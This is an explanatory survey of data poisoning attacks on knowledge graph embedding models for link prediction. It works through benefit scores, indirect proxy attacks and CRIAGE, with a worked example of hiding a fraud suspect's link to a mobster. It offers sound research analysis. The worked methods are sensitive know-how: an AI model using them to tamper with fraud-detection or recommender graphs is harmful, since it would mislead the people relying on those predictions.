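# Adversarial attacks on knowledge graph embedding models for link prediction

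## Knowledge graph embeddings, link prediction and what an attacker can change

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about named things. Each fact is a triple (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (James Cameron, direct, Titanic); some papers call the head the subject and the tail the object. Search engines, online shops, banks and biomedical researchers use such graphs. A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to every entity and relation, and uses these vectors to compute how plausible any triple is, including triples that are not in the graph. An adversarial attack on a KGE model is a deliberate change, nearly always to the graph the model learns from, that makes the model predict the wrong facts.

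*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) uses fraud detection as its running example. A graph contains people and bank accounts, and the model predicts the missing triple (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), where Joe is a mobster. An attacker who wants to protect Karl adds a few invented facts that connect him to Bob, who is not a suspect. After training on the altered graph, the model no longer predicts the link to Joe.

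### Why graphs have gaps

Large knowledge graphs are incomplete because of how they are built. Many are extracted from web text by software, and others are written by volunteers, as Freebase was and Wikidata still is. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, point out that automatic extraction misses correct triples and adds incorrect ones. A triple's absence is therefore weak evidence that it is false. If a bank's graph has no works_with link between Karl and Joe, they may not work together, or nobody may have recorded that they do. The open-world assumption is that missing triples are unknown rather than false.

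Link prediction is the task of predicting missing facts in a knowledge graph. Given a query with one blank, such as (Karl, affiliated_with, ?) or (?, affiliated_with, Joe), the model scores every entity in the graph as a candidate and sorts them by score.

### Scoring and training

The score comes from a function f(h, r, t) of the three vectors for head, relation and tail, and KGE models differ mainly in that function. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE in 2013. It treats a relation as a shift, so that the head vector plus the relation vector should land close to the tail vector:

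f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The double bars stand for distance, and a perfect fit scores zero. Models in practice use tens or hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. Karl is at (0, 0), and affiliated_with is the shift (1, 0). Their sum is (1, 0), and entities closer to that point score higher. Joe, at (1.1, 0), is 0.1 away and ranks first with a score of −0.1. Bob, at (0, 0.2), scores −√(1² + 0.2²), or about −1.02, and Ann, at (3, 0), scores −2.

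Training starts with random values for these coordinates and adjusts them until triples in the graph score higher than triples outside it. Because the graph lists only positive facts, the training program has to create negative ones. It takes a triple from the graph, replaces the head or the tail with another entity, and treats the corrupted triple as false. The usual justification is the local closed-world assumption, under which, if the graph lists a tail for a given head and relation, any tail it does not list counts as wrong. This assumption is convenient but sometimes incorrect. Bhardwaj (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, a doctoral thesis on these attacks, notes that implementations often skip even the check for corrupted triples that are already in the graph, since drawing one is unlikely when the graph is sparse.

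A common training loss for a true triple and a corrupted one is max(0, γ − f(true) + f(corrupted)), which is zero once the true triple's score exceeds the corrupted one's by at least the margin γ. Suppose that (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) were a training fact and that γ were 1. With Ann as the false tail, the loss is max(0, 1 + 0.1 − 2) = 0, so the vectors don't change. With Bob, it is 1 + 0.1 − 1.02 = 0.08, so the next training step adjusts the vectors to widen the gap between the scores. Other set-ups instead classify each triple as true or false, or use a softmax that compares the true tail with all the others.

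The training triples that contain an entity mostly determine its vector's position, whatever the loss function. An attacker can therefore move the vector for the entity Karl by adding or deleting one of Karl's triples before the model is retrained.

### Which relation patterns each model can represent

TransE is a translational, or additive, model. The other large family multiplies vectors. *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data* (Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel, 2011) introduced RESCAL, which factorises a three-way tensor. For a knowledge graph, this tensor is a table of heads by relations by tails, with a 1 wherever a triple exists. RESCAL represents each relation as a full matrix that multiplies the head vector on one side and the tail vector on the other, so with 100 dimensions each relation needs 10,000 numbers. DistMult keeps only the matrix's diagonal, which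 reduces this to 100. ComplEx has the same form as DistMult but uses complex numbers and takes the complex conjugate of the tail, which flips the sign of its imaginary part. ConvE reshapes the head and relation vectors into a grid, runs a convolution over it and takes the dot product of the result with the tail vector.

The scoring function determines which patterns a model can represent. A relation is symmetric if it holds in both directions, as works_with does. Two relations are inverses if each is the other read backwards, like owns and is_owned_by. Composition means that two relations in a chain imply another relation. For example, a person born in a city that lies in a country was born in that country. The entries below follow from the algebra of the scoring functions.

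| Model | Score of (h, r, t) | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ | Only with r close to zero, which pulls the linked entities together | Yes: the inverse of r is −r | Yes: r = r₁ + r₂ |
| RESCAL | hᵀ W t, with a matrix W for each relation | Yes, if W is symmetric | Yes: the inverse of W is its transpose Wᵀ | Approximately: W = W₁W₂ |
| DistMult | Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ | Always, wanted or not | Only between symmetric relations | Approximately, and without direction |
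| ComplEx | real part of Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ | Yes, if r has no imaginary part | Yes: the inverse of r is its conjugate | Approximately: r = r₁ × r₂, element by element |

In TransE, a perfect score means that h + r equals t, so two shifts in a row add up exactly. In a multiplicative model, a high score means only that h times r points in broadly the same direction as t. Bhardwaj and colleagues still assume that h times r approximately equals t, so that they can multiply relation vectors to search for relations that compose. This assumption is a heuristic, and the scoring function does not guarantee that it holds.

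DistMult is flawed because swapping head and tail leaves its score unchanged, so (Karl, owns, Account) and (Account, owns, Karl) come out equally plausible. TransE works poorly when one head has many tails for the same relation. If Karl has two credit cards, adding the relation vector to Karl's embedding has to lead to both cards, so training pulls their embeddings towards the same point.

Being able to represent a pattern is also different from having learned it. In *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017) built small artificial graphs whose test facts followed from a symmetry rule but whose training facts held no evidence of that rule. DistMult, which treats every relation as symmetric regardless of the evidence, scored 96.0 out of 100 on a precision-recall measure. ComplEx scored 45.0, which rose to 90.6 when the researchers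 trained it with the rule itself.

### Ranking the candidates

To test a model, researchers hold back some triples, hide the tail of each in turn and record the true tail's rank among all the candidates. Then they do the same for the head. If the held-back triple is (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) and the model ranks the only three candidates in the order Joe, Bob, Ann, the true tail's rank is 1.

A query can have several right answers. Suppose the held-back fact is (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), the training set already links Karl to Joe, and the model ranks Joe first and Bob second. Filtered ranking removes every other known triple from the list before counting, so Bob's rank becomes 1. Nearly all the results in this field use filtered ranking. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that an attacker who wants a false answer to outrank the true one therefore cannot just add the false answer to the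 graph, because the filter would remove it from the ranking.

Two metrics recur throughout. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct entity. Hits@k is the share of test triples whose correct entity ranks in the top k. For three test triples with ranks 1, 2 and 10, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53, Hits@1 is one third and Hits@10 is 1. Researchers avoid the mean rank because a single bad rank can distort it. If the rank of 10 became 1,000, the mean rank would rise from 4.3 to 334, while MRR would fall only to 0.50.

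Because of this weighting, an attack that looks strong by MRR may have moved its targets down by only a place or two. Pushing Joe from first place to second lowers his reciprocal rank by 0.5, whereas pushing him from tenth to twentieth lowers it by only 0.05.

### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker is trying to achieve, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), presented as the first study of the vulnerability of KGE, set out a threat model that later papers largely kept. The attacker picks a target triple that is absent from the training set and tries either to degrade its plausibility or to promote it. Karl's case is an example of degrading, while a seller who wanted a product recommended more often would be promoting. Most of the experiments degrade targets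 that the unattacked model ranks near the top, because a fact that already ranks low can't fall much further.

These attacks are all targeted. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proposed an untargeted setting, in which the attacker tries to lower accuracy over all test triples without knowing which they are. They argue that targeted attacks are impractical because someone who tampers with a recommender's graph cannot know which pairs of users and items it will later have to score. That seems right for recommendation but much less so for fraud. Bhardwaj gives the example of insurance fraudsters, who know which facts about themselves they want a model to miss.

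The weaker point of the targeted papers seems to be what they assume the attacker knows. Most assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's design and can read its trained vectors. Karl is unlikely to have the bank's embeddings. Bhardwaj concedes that black-box settings, where the attacker lacks this access, are more realistic, but defends the white-box choice as a test of the worst case, citing the computer security rule that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy. Zhao and colleagues give their attacker no access to the victim model. They do so for scientific as well as practical reasons, since edits tuned to TransE may reveal more about TransE than about the graph and may fail on other models.

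The attacker can usually change only the training triples, through adversarial deletions or adversarial additions, and cannot alter the vectors or the training code. The attacker also cannot add new entities, because a KGE model can only make predictions about entities that were in its training data. A budget limits the number of edits. Zhang and colleagues set it per target, while Zhao and colleagues set a single total for the whole graph. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) allow one edit per target in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*.

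Many attacks also confine the edits to the target's neighbourhood, the training triples that share an entity with the target triple. According to Bhardwaj, the 2019 experiments of Zhang's group edited only facts around the head entity, while another attack from the same year edited only facts around the tail. She reimplemented both to use facts around either entity before comparing them. The limit makes the search more manageable, but the number of possible additions is still enormous. In FB15k-237, a standard test graph with 14,541 entities and 237 relations, a new fact about a given head could use any relation and any tail, giving about 3.4 million possibilities. Candidates for deletion number in the thousands at most.

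Data poisoning changes the training data so that the resulting model fails in a chosen way. An evasion attack instead alters the input to a trained model, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph before a classifier labels it. Evasion is rare against KGE models, which score a triple from stored vectors without using the graph again.

### Adversarial regularisation is a different thing

The word "adversarial" is also used in work that doesn't involve attacks on data. The 2017 method of Minervini and colleagues starts from a logical rule that should hold, for example that if X is a kind of Y and Y is a kind of Z, then X is a kind of Z. The adversary is a part of the training program that searches for vectors for X, Y and Z that make the model violate the rule as much as possible. The penalty for a violation is max(0, score of the premises − score of the conclusion), where the score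 of the premises is the lower of the two premise scores. Training alternates between this search and updating the model to reduce the penalty.

The vectors that the adversary finds need not belong to any real entity, and no triple enters or leaves the graph. On FB122, a subset of Freebase about people, places and sport, the method raised MRR from 0.628 to 0.675 for DistMult and from 0.641 to 0.698 for ComplEx. Most of the gain came from test facts that the rules imply. ComplEx rose from 0.887 to 0.984 on those facts, but only from 0.329 to 0.338 on the rest. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish this line of work from poisoning because its adversarial samples are not inputs that anyone could put into a graph and because it aims to improve predictions.

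### How an attack experiment runs

Formally, a poisoning attack is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The attacker looks for the altered graph G′ that maximises the damage A(θ′), where θ′ are the vectors that training on G′ would produce. The direct solution is to train a new model for every candidate edit and keep the most harmful edit. This is impractical with millions of candidates per target, so published attacks estimate the damage with less computation, and they differ mainly in how they do so.

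Testing an attack takes far less training than searching for one. Experimenters train a victim model on the clean graph and select targets from the test triples that it ranks well. They use the attack to select edits, apply them to the graph, and train a new model from scratch with the same settings. They then rank the targets again and report the change in MRR as (poisoned − original)/original × 100. If Joe were the only target and fell from first to second, MRR would drop from 1 to 0.5, a change of −50%.

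The definition of "ranks well" varies even within one thesis. Bhardwaj used only targets ranked first for deletion attacks, because some of these attacks were slow to compute, and any target ranked in the top ten for addition attacks.

Random edits serve as the control. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew 100 targets that the victim model had ranked first, so the original MRR was 1.00. They deleted random triples from anywhere in the graph and retrained the model. On WN18RR, the sparser of their two test graphs, the targets' MRR stayed between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model. On FB15k-237 it fell to between 0.63 and 0.75. At one edit per target, they deleted only about a hundred of the 272,115 training triples, probably too few to cause such a large drop. The way they selected the targets is a more likely cause, because triples ranked first in one training run will often rank second or third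 in the next, even without an attack. A 40% drop on FB15k-237 is therefore hard to interpret without subtracting the drop that random edits produce.

### The benchmark graphs

Researchers have tested nearly every attack in this literature on one or more of four graphs extracted from two older resources, Freebase and WordNet. Freebase was an encyclopaedic graph that volunteers compiled. WordNet is a dictionary-like database of English in which language specialists linked word senses by relations such as "is a kind of".

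| Benchmark | Origin | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | Freebase | 14,951 | 1,345 |
| FB15k-237 | FB15k, without inverse and equivalent relations | 14,541 | 237 |
| WN18 | WordNet | 40,943 | 18 |
| WN18RR | WN18, without inverse relations | 40,943 | 11 |

The newer versions, FB15k-237 and WN18RR, were created because the training data in FB15k and WN18 revealed answers to the test set. For example, if (Account, is_owned_by, Karl) is in the training set, a model can predict (Karl, owns, Account) just by reversing the relation. Bhardwaj reports that Toutanova and Chen found in 2015 that many FB15k test pairs were already linked in the training data, so a simple model using observed features could match the best results of the time. They created FB15k-237 by keeping the most frequent relations and removing redundant ones. Dettmers and colleagues similarly removed redundant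 relations from WN18 in 2018 to create WN18RR.

Of the two cleaned graphs, FB15k-237 is much denser, with about 19 training triples per entity compared with about two in WN18RR. Deleting one triple therefore removes a far larger share of what a model can learn about an entity in WN18RR.

Leakage probably distorts attack results as well as accuracy. On FB15k or WN18, a correct prediction can depend almost entirely on a single inverse fact, so an attacker who finds and deletes that fact can easily change the prediction. Attackers don't have this advantage on the cleaned graphs. Zhang and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on FB15k and WN18.

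## The direct and indirect attacks of 2019, which move an entity's embedding

Zhang and colleagues presented their attacks at the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Earlier attacks on other kinds of graph learning assumed a graph with one type of node and one type of link, such as a network of friendships, and some worked only on embedding methods that reduce to matrix factorisation. Knowledge graphs have many types of link, and KGE models are too varied for that reduction to work in general. Zhang's group therefore started from the scoring function, which every KGE model has, and looked for edits that would lower the target triple's score by moving one of its vectors.

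### Why the attack leaves relations alone

The score of (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) depends on three vectors, and an attacker could in principle try to move any of them. Zhang and colleagues move only entity vectors, because a relation appears in far more facts than an entity does, so a few edits hardly affect the relation's vector. They cite Freebase as having over 30 million entities and only 1,345 relations, although 1,345 is the number of relations in the FB15k extract. The benchmarks also have far more training triples per relation than per entity, about 1,150 versus 19 in FB15k-237 and about 7,900 versus two in WN18RR.

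These are averages, and some relations in FB15k are rare. An attacker could perhaps move the embedding of a relation that appears in only a few facts, but the 2019 experiments didn't try this. Moving it would also change the model's answers about every other entity that uses the relation, which is a disadvantage for an attacker who only wants to protect Karl.

### The direct attack

The direct attack edits facts about an entity in the target triple. Suppose the attacker chooses the head, Karl. The attacker first works out where Karl's vector should go, using the gradient of the target's score:

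δ = −ε · ∂f(h, r, t)/∂h

The derivative gives the direction in which moving the head's embedding would raise the target's score fastest. The minus sign reverses that direction, and the attacker sets the step size ε.

In the two-dimensional TransE example, Karl is at (0, 0), affiliated_with is the shift (1, 0) and Joe is at (1.1, 0). Adding the relation to Karl gives (1, 0), just to the left of Joe, so moving Karl further left lowers Joe's score. With a step of 0.8, δ is (−0.8, 0) and Karl should move to (−0.8, 0). Adding the relation then gives (0.2, 0). Joe is now 0.9 away and scores −0.9, while Bob, at (0, 0.2), scores about −0.28 and ranks first. A shift of about 0.47 would have been enough to put Bob ahead.

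The attacker can't write this new position into the model and has to find edits that will make training produce it. Zhang and colleagues give every candidate edit a "perturbation benefit score". For deleting one of Karl's facts, with relation r′ and tail t′, the score is

η⁻ = f(h, r′, t′) − λ₁ f(h + δ, r′, t′)

where λ₁ is a weight. The formula compares how well the fact fits Karl's present position with how well it would fit the position the attacker wants. Suppose Karl has two facts in the training graph. One is (Karl, owns, Account42), with owns at (0, 1) and Account42 at (0, 1). The other is (Karl, lives_in, Dublin), with lives_in at (0, −1) and Dublin at (−0.6, −1). With λ₁ at 1, the scores are as follows.

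| Fact | Fit with Karl at (0, 0) | Fit with Karl at (−0.8, 0) | Benefit of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Karl, owns, Account42) | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| (Karl, lives_in, Dublin) | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The attacker should delete the ownership fact. It fits Karl's current embedding perfectly and would fit badly after the move, so during training it keeps the embedding where it is. The Dublin fact already pulls the embedding to the left, so deleting it would work against the attacker.

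This choice is easy to check if the other vectors stay fixed. Without the ownership fact, Karl's best position is (−0.6, 0), which satisfies the Dublin fact exactly. Joe then scores −0.7 and Bob about −0.45, so the attack succeeds even though Karl has moved less than planned. If the attacker had deleted the Dublin fact instead, Karl would have stayed at (0, 0) and Joe would still rank first.

For additions, the attacker wants the opposite kind of fact, one that fits Karl's new position better than the old one:

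η⁺ = λ₂ f(h + δ, r′, t′) − λ₃ f(h, r′, t′)

An account at (−0.8, 1) would be ideal. The invented fact that Karl owns it scores −0.8 at Karl's current position and 0 at the new one, so adding this fact has a benefit of 0.8 when both weights are 1. The attacker ranks the candidate edits by benefit and makes as many of the top ones as the budget allows.

RESCAL scores a fact as hᵀWt, so the gradient with respect to the head is Wt, which doesn't depend on h. With λ₁ at 1, Karl's own vector cancels out of the deletion score, leaving η⁻ = ε (Wt)·(W′t′), where ε is the step size and W′ and t′ are the candidate fact's relation matrix and tail vector. The attacker therefore deletes the fact whose gradient with respect to Karl's vector has the largest dot product with the target's gradient.

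The method is fast because it never retrains the model to choose an edit. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a laptop with 4 GB of memory, where choosing direct deletions took an average of 0.13 seconds per target and choosing direct additions took 3.36 seconds. The additions were that fast only because the attack scored a random sample of the roughly 20 million combinations of relation and tail that FB15k allows for each head. The paper doesn't give the sample size, and the code isn't public, so Bhardwaj and colleagues had to try a high and a low value when they reimplemented the attack.

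The approximations that make the attack fast also make it less accurate. The benefit score holds every vector except Karl's fixed, whereas retraining moves all of them. The attack also scores each edit separately, so the top four deletions may not be the best set of four. Finally, the attack lowers the target's score, while the experiments measure its rank. If Bob weren't in the graph, moving Karl to (−0.8, 0) would cut Joe's score from −0.1 to −0.9 without changing the ranking, because Ann's score would still be much lower, at −2.8.

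### What the direct attack achieved

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random test triples from each of FB15k and WN18 as targets. They attacked 50-dimensional versions of TransE, RESCAL and TransR, a variant of TransE that projects entities into a separate space for each relation before applying the shift. As a control, they made the same number and kind of edits but picked the facts at random.

The 2019 experiments used randomly chosen targets, so about half of the FB15k targets were already outside the top ten before any attack. This left less room for a fall than in most later work. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses only targets that all four of its victim models rank first. But random selection makes the 2019 controls easier to interpret, because randomly chosen targets should rise about as often as they fall when the model is retrained, whereas targets chosen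 for ranking first can only drop.

Each cell below gives the targets' MRR on the clean graph, after random edits and after the direct attack, in that order.

| Direct attack | Edits per target | TransE | TransR | RESCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, FB15k | 4 | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.19 / 0.13 |
| Deletion, WN18 | 1 | 0.39 / 0.36 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.02 |
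| Addition, FB15k | 8 | 0.26 / 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.20 / 0.17 |
| Addition, WN18 | 6 | 0.39 / 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.30 |

On WN18, the attack cut TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11 and RESCAL's Hits@10 from 0.72 to 0.05 by deleting one fact per target. Random deletions lowered MRR by at most 0.03. On FB15k, the attack took four deletions per target to lower TransE's MRR from 0.26 to 0.19. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to density, since an entity in WN18 has far fewer facts than one in FB15k.

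Besides density, the deletion of inverse facts may also help explain the fall to 0.02 after a single deletion. The training data of both graphs often contain the target's inverse, and in WN18 there is little else to predict the target from once that fact is gone. But the paper's formal definition of the candidates includes only facts with Karl as the head, which excludes the inverse of (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) because Karl is its tail. Elsewhere the paper describes the candidates more loosely, as facts that "directly involve" the entity. Without the code, it is hard to know which definition produced these numbers.

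The evidence that the additions work is much weaker. On FB15k, adding eight chosen facts per target lowered TransE's MRR to 0.24, the same value as adding eight random facts. On WN18, the attack did more damage than random additions, but for TransE, random additions still produced half of the 0.18 drop. Bhardwaj and colleagues reran the attacks in 2021 on the two cleaned graphs and found a similar pattern against TransE. Direct deletions did more damage than random ones, while direct additions did about as much as random ones.

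Zhang and colleagues also varied the budget for TransE on WN18, allowing up to four deletions or eight additions, and found that each further edit did less damage. They suggest this happens because the most valuable edits run out. The metric probably contributes too, since reciprocal rank barely changes once a target is far down the list.

### The indirect attack

The indirect attack leaves the facts about Karl and Joe unchanged and edits facts about other entities, which affect the prediction about Karl and Joe through training. It is meant to be harder to detect, since someone who suspects tampering would look first at the facts about Karl and Joe. The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes it as a way around the sanity checks that might catch a direct attack.

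The attacker picks a path of linked entities that starts at Karl and ends K steps away at a proxy entity, the one whose facts the attacker will edit. Any entities in between are intermediate entities. The attacker knows the shift δ that Karl should make and works outwards from there. For Karl's neighbour on the path, with vector e₁ and linking relation r₁, the attacker looks for the shift ε₁, of fixed length, that maximises

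f(h + δ, r₁, e₁ + ε₁) − f(h, r₁, e₁ + ε₁)

The neighbour should move to where the linking fact fits Karl's new position better than the old one. The same calculation then gives the shift for each later entity on the path, ending with the proxy. The attacker scores edits to the proxy's facts with the same two benefit formulas as in the direct attack.

Account42 can serve as a proxy one step from Karl. The attacker wants to move Karl by (−0.8, 0). The fact that Karl owns the account currently fits perfectly, so the best shift of length 0.8 for the account is also (−0.8, 0). The attacker deletes or invents facts about the account, such as which branch holds it, to push it to the left. Retraining should then pull Karl left too, because the graph still contains the ownership fact. The direct attack would have deleted that fact because it holds Karl in place.

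How far Karl follows depends on how many other facts he has. As a rough guide, if n facts pull on Karl equally and one of them shifts by 0.8, Karl moves by 0.8/n. That is 0.4 with two facts but only 0.04 with twenty. On a longer path, every intermediate entity dilutes the effect again. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the benefit score:

λ log(average number of facts per entity on the path + largest number of facts for any one of them)

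The average represents the general dilution. The maximum is included because a single well-connected entity can block the whole path. They call this an empirical scoring function, and it only roughly approximates the dilution, which multiplies from step to step.

The experiments can't show whether the penalty helps, because Zhang and colleagues set K to 1 throughout. With one step there are no intermediate entities, so the sum in the printed formula is empty. Even if the sum is meant to include Karl, he has the same number of facts whichever neighbour serves as the proxy, so the penalty can't change which edits the attacker picks.

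The argument that indirect attacks are hard to detect is also weaker at one step, where the defender has fewer facts to check than at greater distances. Zhang and colleagues point out that this number grows exponentially with distance. If every entity appears in about 40 facts, checking Karl means reading 40, checking his neighbours as well means about 1,600, and another step brings the total to around 64,000. Zhang and colleagues add that a defender who found the suspicious facts still couldn't tell which prediction they were meant to change, which is true at any distance. But they ran no detection test, and the indirect attack needs many more edits, up to 60 per target compared with eight for the direct attack.

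### Do the indirect results exceed the noise?

The layout is the same as before, with MRR on the clean graph, after random edits and after the attack.

| Indirect attack | Edits per target | TransE | TransR | RESCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, FB15k | 20 | 0.26 / 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Deletion, WN18 | 5 | 0.39 / 0.44 / 0.35 | 0.44 / 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.42 / 0.38 |
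| Addition, FB15k | 60 | 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.19 / 0.19 / 0.17 |
| Addition, WN18 | 20 | 0.39 / 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.44 / 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.39 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the indirect attacks are also effective, but their result for deletions against TransE on WN18 is a reason for caution. The attack lowered MRR from 0.39 to 0.35, while random deletions changed it more, raising it from 0.39 to 0.44. There is no obvious reason why deleting random facts about Karl's neighbours should improve predictions about Karl. The most likely explanation is that retraining alone can move the average for 100 targets by this much.

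Later evidence on random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, supports this reading. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven models, including TransE, with five seeds each on graphs that included WN18RR and FB15k-237. MRR over the whole test set was similar across seeds, but the top predictions for individual queries changed substantially. Varying a single source of randomness, such as the starting vectors, the order of the training triples or the choice of negative examples, caused about as much instability as varying all of them together. Reusing one seed for the clean and poisoned models would therefore probably not remove the noise, since adding or deleting triples changes the order of the rest.

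A small sample makes this worse. Suppose a typical target's reciprocal rank rises or falls at random by 0.3 between two training runs. These changes nearly cancel when averaged over the 20,438 test triples of FB15k-237, shifting the mean by about 0.002. Over 100 targets, they shift it by about 0.03, which is the size of many of the effects in the table.

Still, the indirect results are probably not all noise. In all twelve comparisons, the attacked model did worse than both the clean model and the random control. Noise alone would rarely be so consistent, although the comparisons aren't independent, because each clean score appears in two of them and the models on each graph share the same targets. On FB15k, the random edits never moved MRR by more than 0.01, while the attack lowered it by 0.02 to 0.04. That looks like a real effect, but a very small one for 20 or 60 edits per target. On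 WN18, the random edits moved MRR by up to 0.05, and only the additions against TransE and TransR had larger effects, lowering it by 0.07 and 0.10. The other four WN18 results could be chance. Zhang and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no measure of spread, so separating the attack's effect from noise would require training the clean and poisoned models repeatedly with different seeds.

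## Estimating how much one training fact matters

The benefit score of Zhang and colleagues compares how well a fact fits two positions of an entity, but it doesn't estimate where the entity would end up without the fact. An attacker wants to know the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the target's score when the model is retrained without one particular fact. Measuring it directly takes too long. Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, put one training run on FB15k-237 at about 15 minutes. At that rate, retraining once without each of the roughly 270,000 training triples would take more than seven years, far longer than the two months they state.

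Several methods instead estimate the effect from a single trained model. Most began as ways to explain predictions. The training fact that contributed most to predicting Karl's affiliation with Joe helps explain that prediction, and it is also the fact an attacker should delete.

### How CRIAGE estimates the shift in an entity's vector

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, introduced CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits). It chooses one edit per target fact and considers only facts with the same tail as the target. For the target (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), a candidate might be (Bob, phones, Joe).

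The method starts from a property of multiplicative models, whose score is a dot product between the tail's vector and a vector z that combines the head and the relation:

f(h, r, t) = z · t

In DistMult, z is the element-by-element product of h and r. In ConvE, it is the output of the convolutional network. The logistic function turns the score into a probability p, and training pushes p towards 1 for facts in the graph.

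Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that an edit changes only the tail's vector. A fact about Bob and Joe affects Joe's vector directly, but it affects the vectors for Karl and affiliated_with only through other facts. With those two vectors held fixed, only Joe's new vector has to be computed.

Before the edit, training has settled, so the gradient of the loss with respect to Joe's vector is zero. A new fact with combined vector z′ adds −log p to the loss, and the gradient of this term is −(1 − p)z′. Joe's vector then has to shift by some amount Δt until the total gradient is zero again. For a small shift, the gradient changes in proportion to the curvature of the loss, which gives

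−(1 − p)z′ + (H + p(1 − p)z′z′ᵀ)Δt = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the original loss with respect to Joe's vector. The other term in the bracket is the curvature that the new fact adds. Solving for the shift gives

Δt = (1 − p)(H + p(1 − p)z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹z′

and the target's score changes by z · Δt. This is a first-order estimate because it treats the gradient as a straight line near Joe's present position.

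Unlike the benefit score, the Hessian H accounts for how strongly the training facts constrain Joe's embedding. If many facts constrain it, H is large and the embedding moves little. The factor 1 − p reduces the estimated effect of a fact to which the model already assigns a probability near 1.

For deletions, CRIAGE uses the same expression with the sign reversed. Suppose Joe's embedding is (0, 2.2), Karl and affiliated_with combine to z = (1, 1), and H is the identity matrix. The target then scores 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9. Joe is the tail of two training facts.

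| Fact | z′ | Probability p | Shift attributed to the fact | Estimated loss of target score if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Bob, phones, Joe) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 |
| (Ann, works_for, Joe) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 |

The attacker should delete Bob's fact, even though the model is much more confident of Ann's. Strictly, deleting a fact also removes its curvature, so the formula for deletions should subtract the second term in the bracket, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues add it. Subtracting it gives estimates of 0.67 and 0.11. The ranking stays the same here, but the correction could change it for an entity with few facts, because one fact then supplies much of the curvature.

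To check the estimate, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took ten random targets from each of two tiny graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104 entities). They deleted each neighbouring fact in turn, retrained the model and ranked the facts by their true effect. The Spearman rank correlation between the CRIAGE ranking and the true one (1 means identical order) was 0.94 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship. Ranking facts by the model's confidence in them gave correlations of about zero.

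### Why CRIAGE is confined to multiplicative models

The derivation works only if the score is linear in the tail's vector. TransE's score is based on a distance, so a fact's pull on Joe's vector depends on where that vector is relative to h′ + r′, and the curvature has several more terms. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derive a TransE version in an appendix but ran no experiments with it. As printed, that version omits the minus sign before the distance, so a worse fit would receive a higher probability.

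CRIAGE also restricts the choice of loss function. Lawrence and colleagues point out that it works with the logistic function but not with a softmax, in which the probability of one tail depends on the scores of all the others.

### Turning a vector back into a triple

CRIAGE can score every possible deletion, but there are too many possible additions to try them all. YAGO3-10, a graph with 123,170 entities and 37 relations, allows about 4.5 million additions for each target.

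CRIAGE avoids this search by treating z′ as a free vector. It uses gradient steps to find the z′ that would lower the target's score the most, and then has to find a head and a relation that produce it. For this, Pezeshkpour and colleagues train an inverter network, which is a kind of autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The compressing half is the KGE model's own procedure for combining a head and a relation into a vector, and it stays fixed. They train only the other half, the decoder, to recover the head and relation from that vector.

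On the test sets of WN18 and YAGO3-10, the decoder correctly recovered both the subject and the relation for 89.5% to 98.0% of pairs. Those vectors came from real pairs, whereas the vector the optimiser finds may not correspond to any pair. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report how much of the estimated damage remains after decoding.

The facts CRIAGE adds are often absurd. To attack the prediction that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam, it added the fact that Gmina Krzeszyce, a Polish municipality, has the gender Amsterdam. To attack the prediction that Jalna District is in India, it added the fact that the United States has won the prize India. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that the additions are mostly attempts to change the type of the target's tail by linking it to a head and relation that require a different type of entity. Checking entity types would catch many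 of them.

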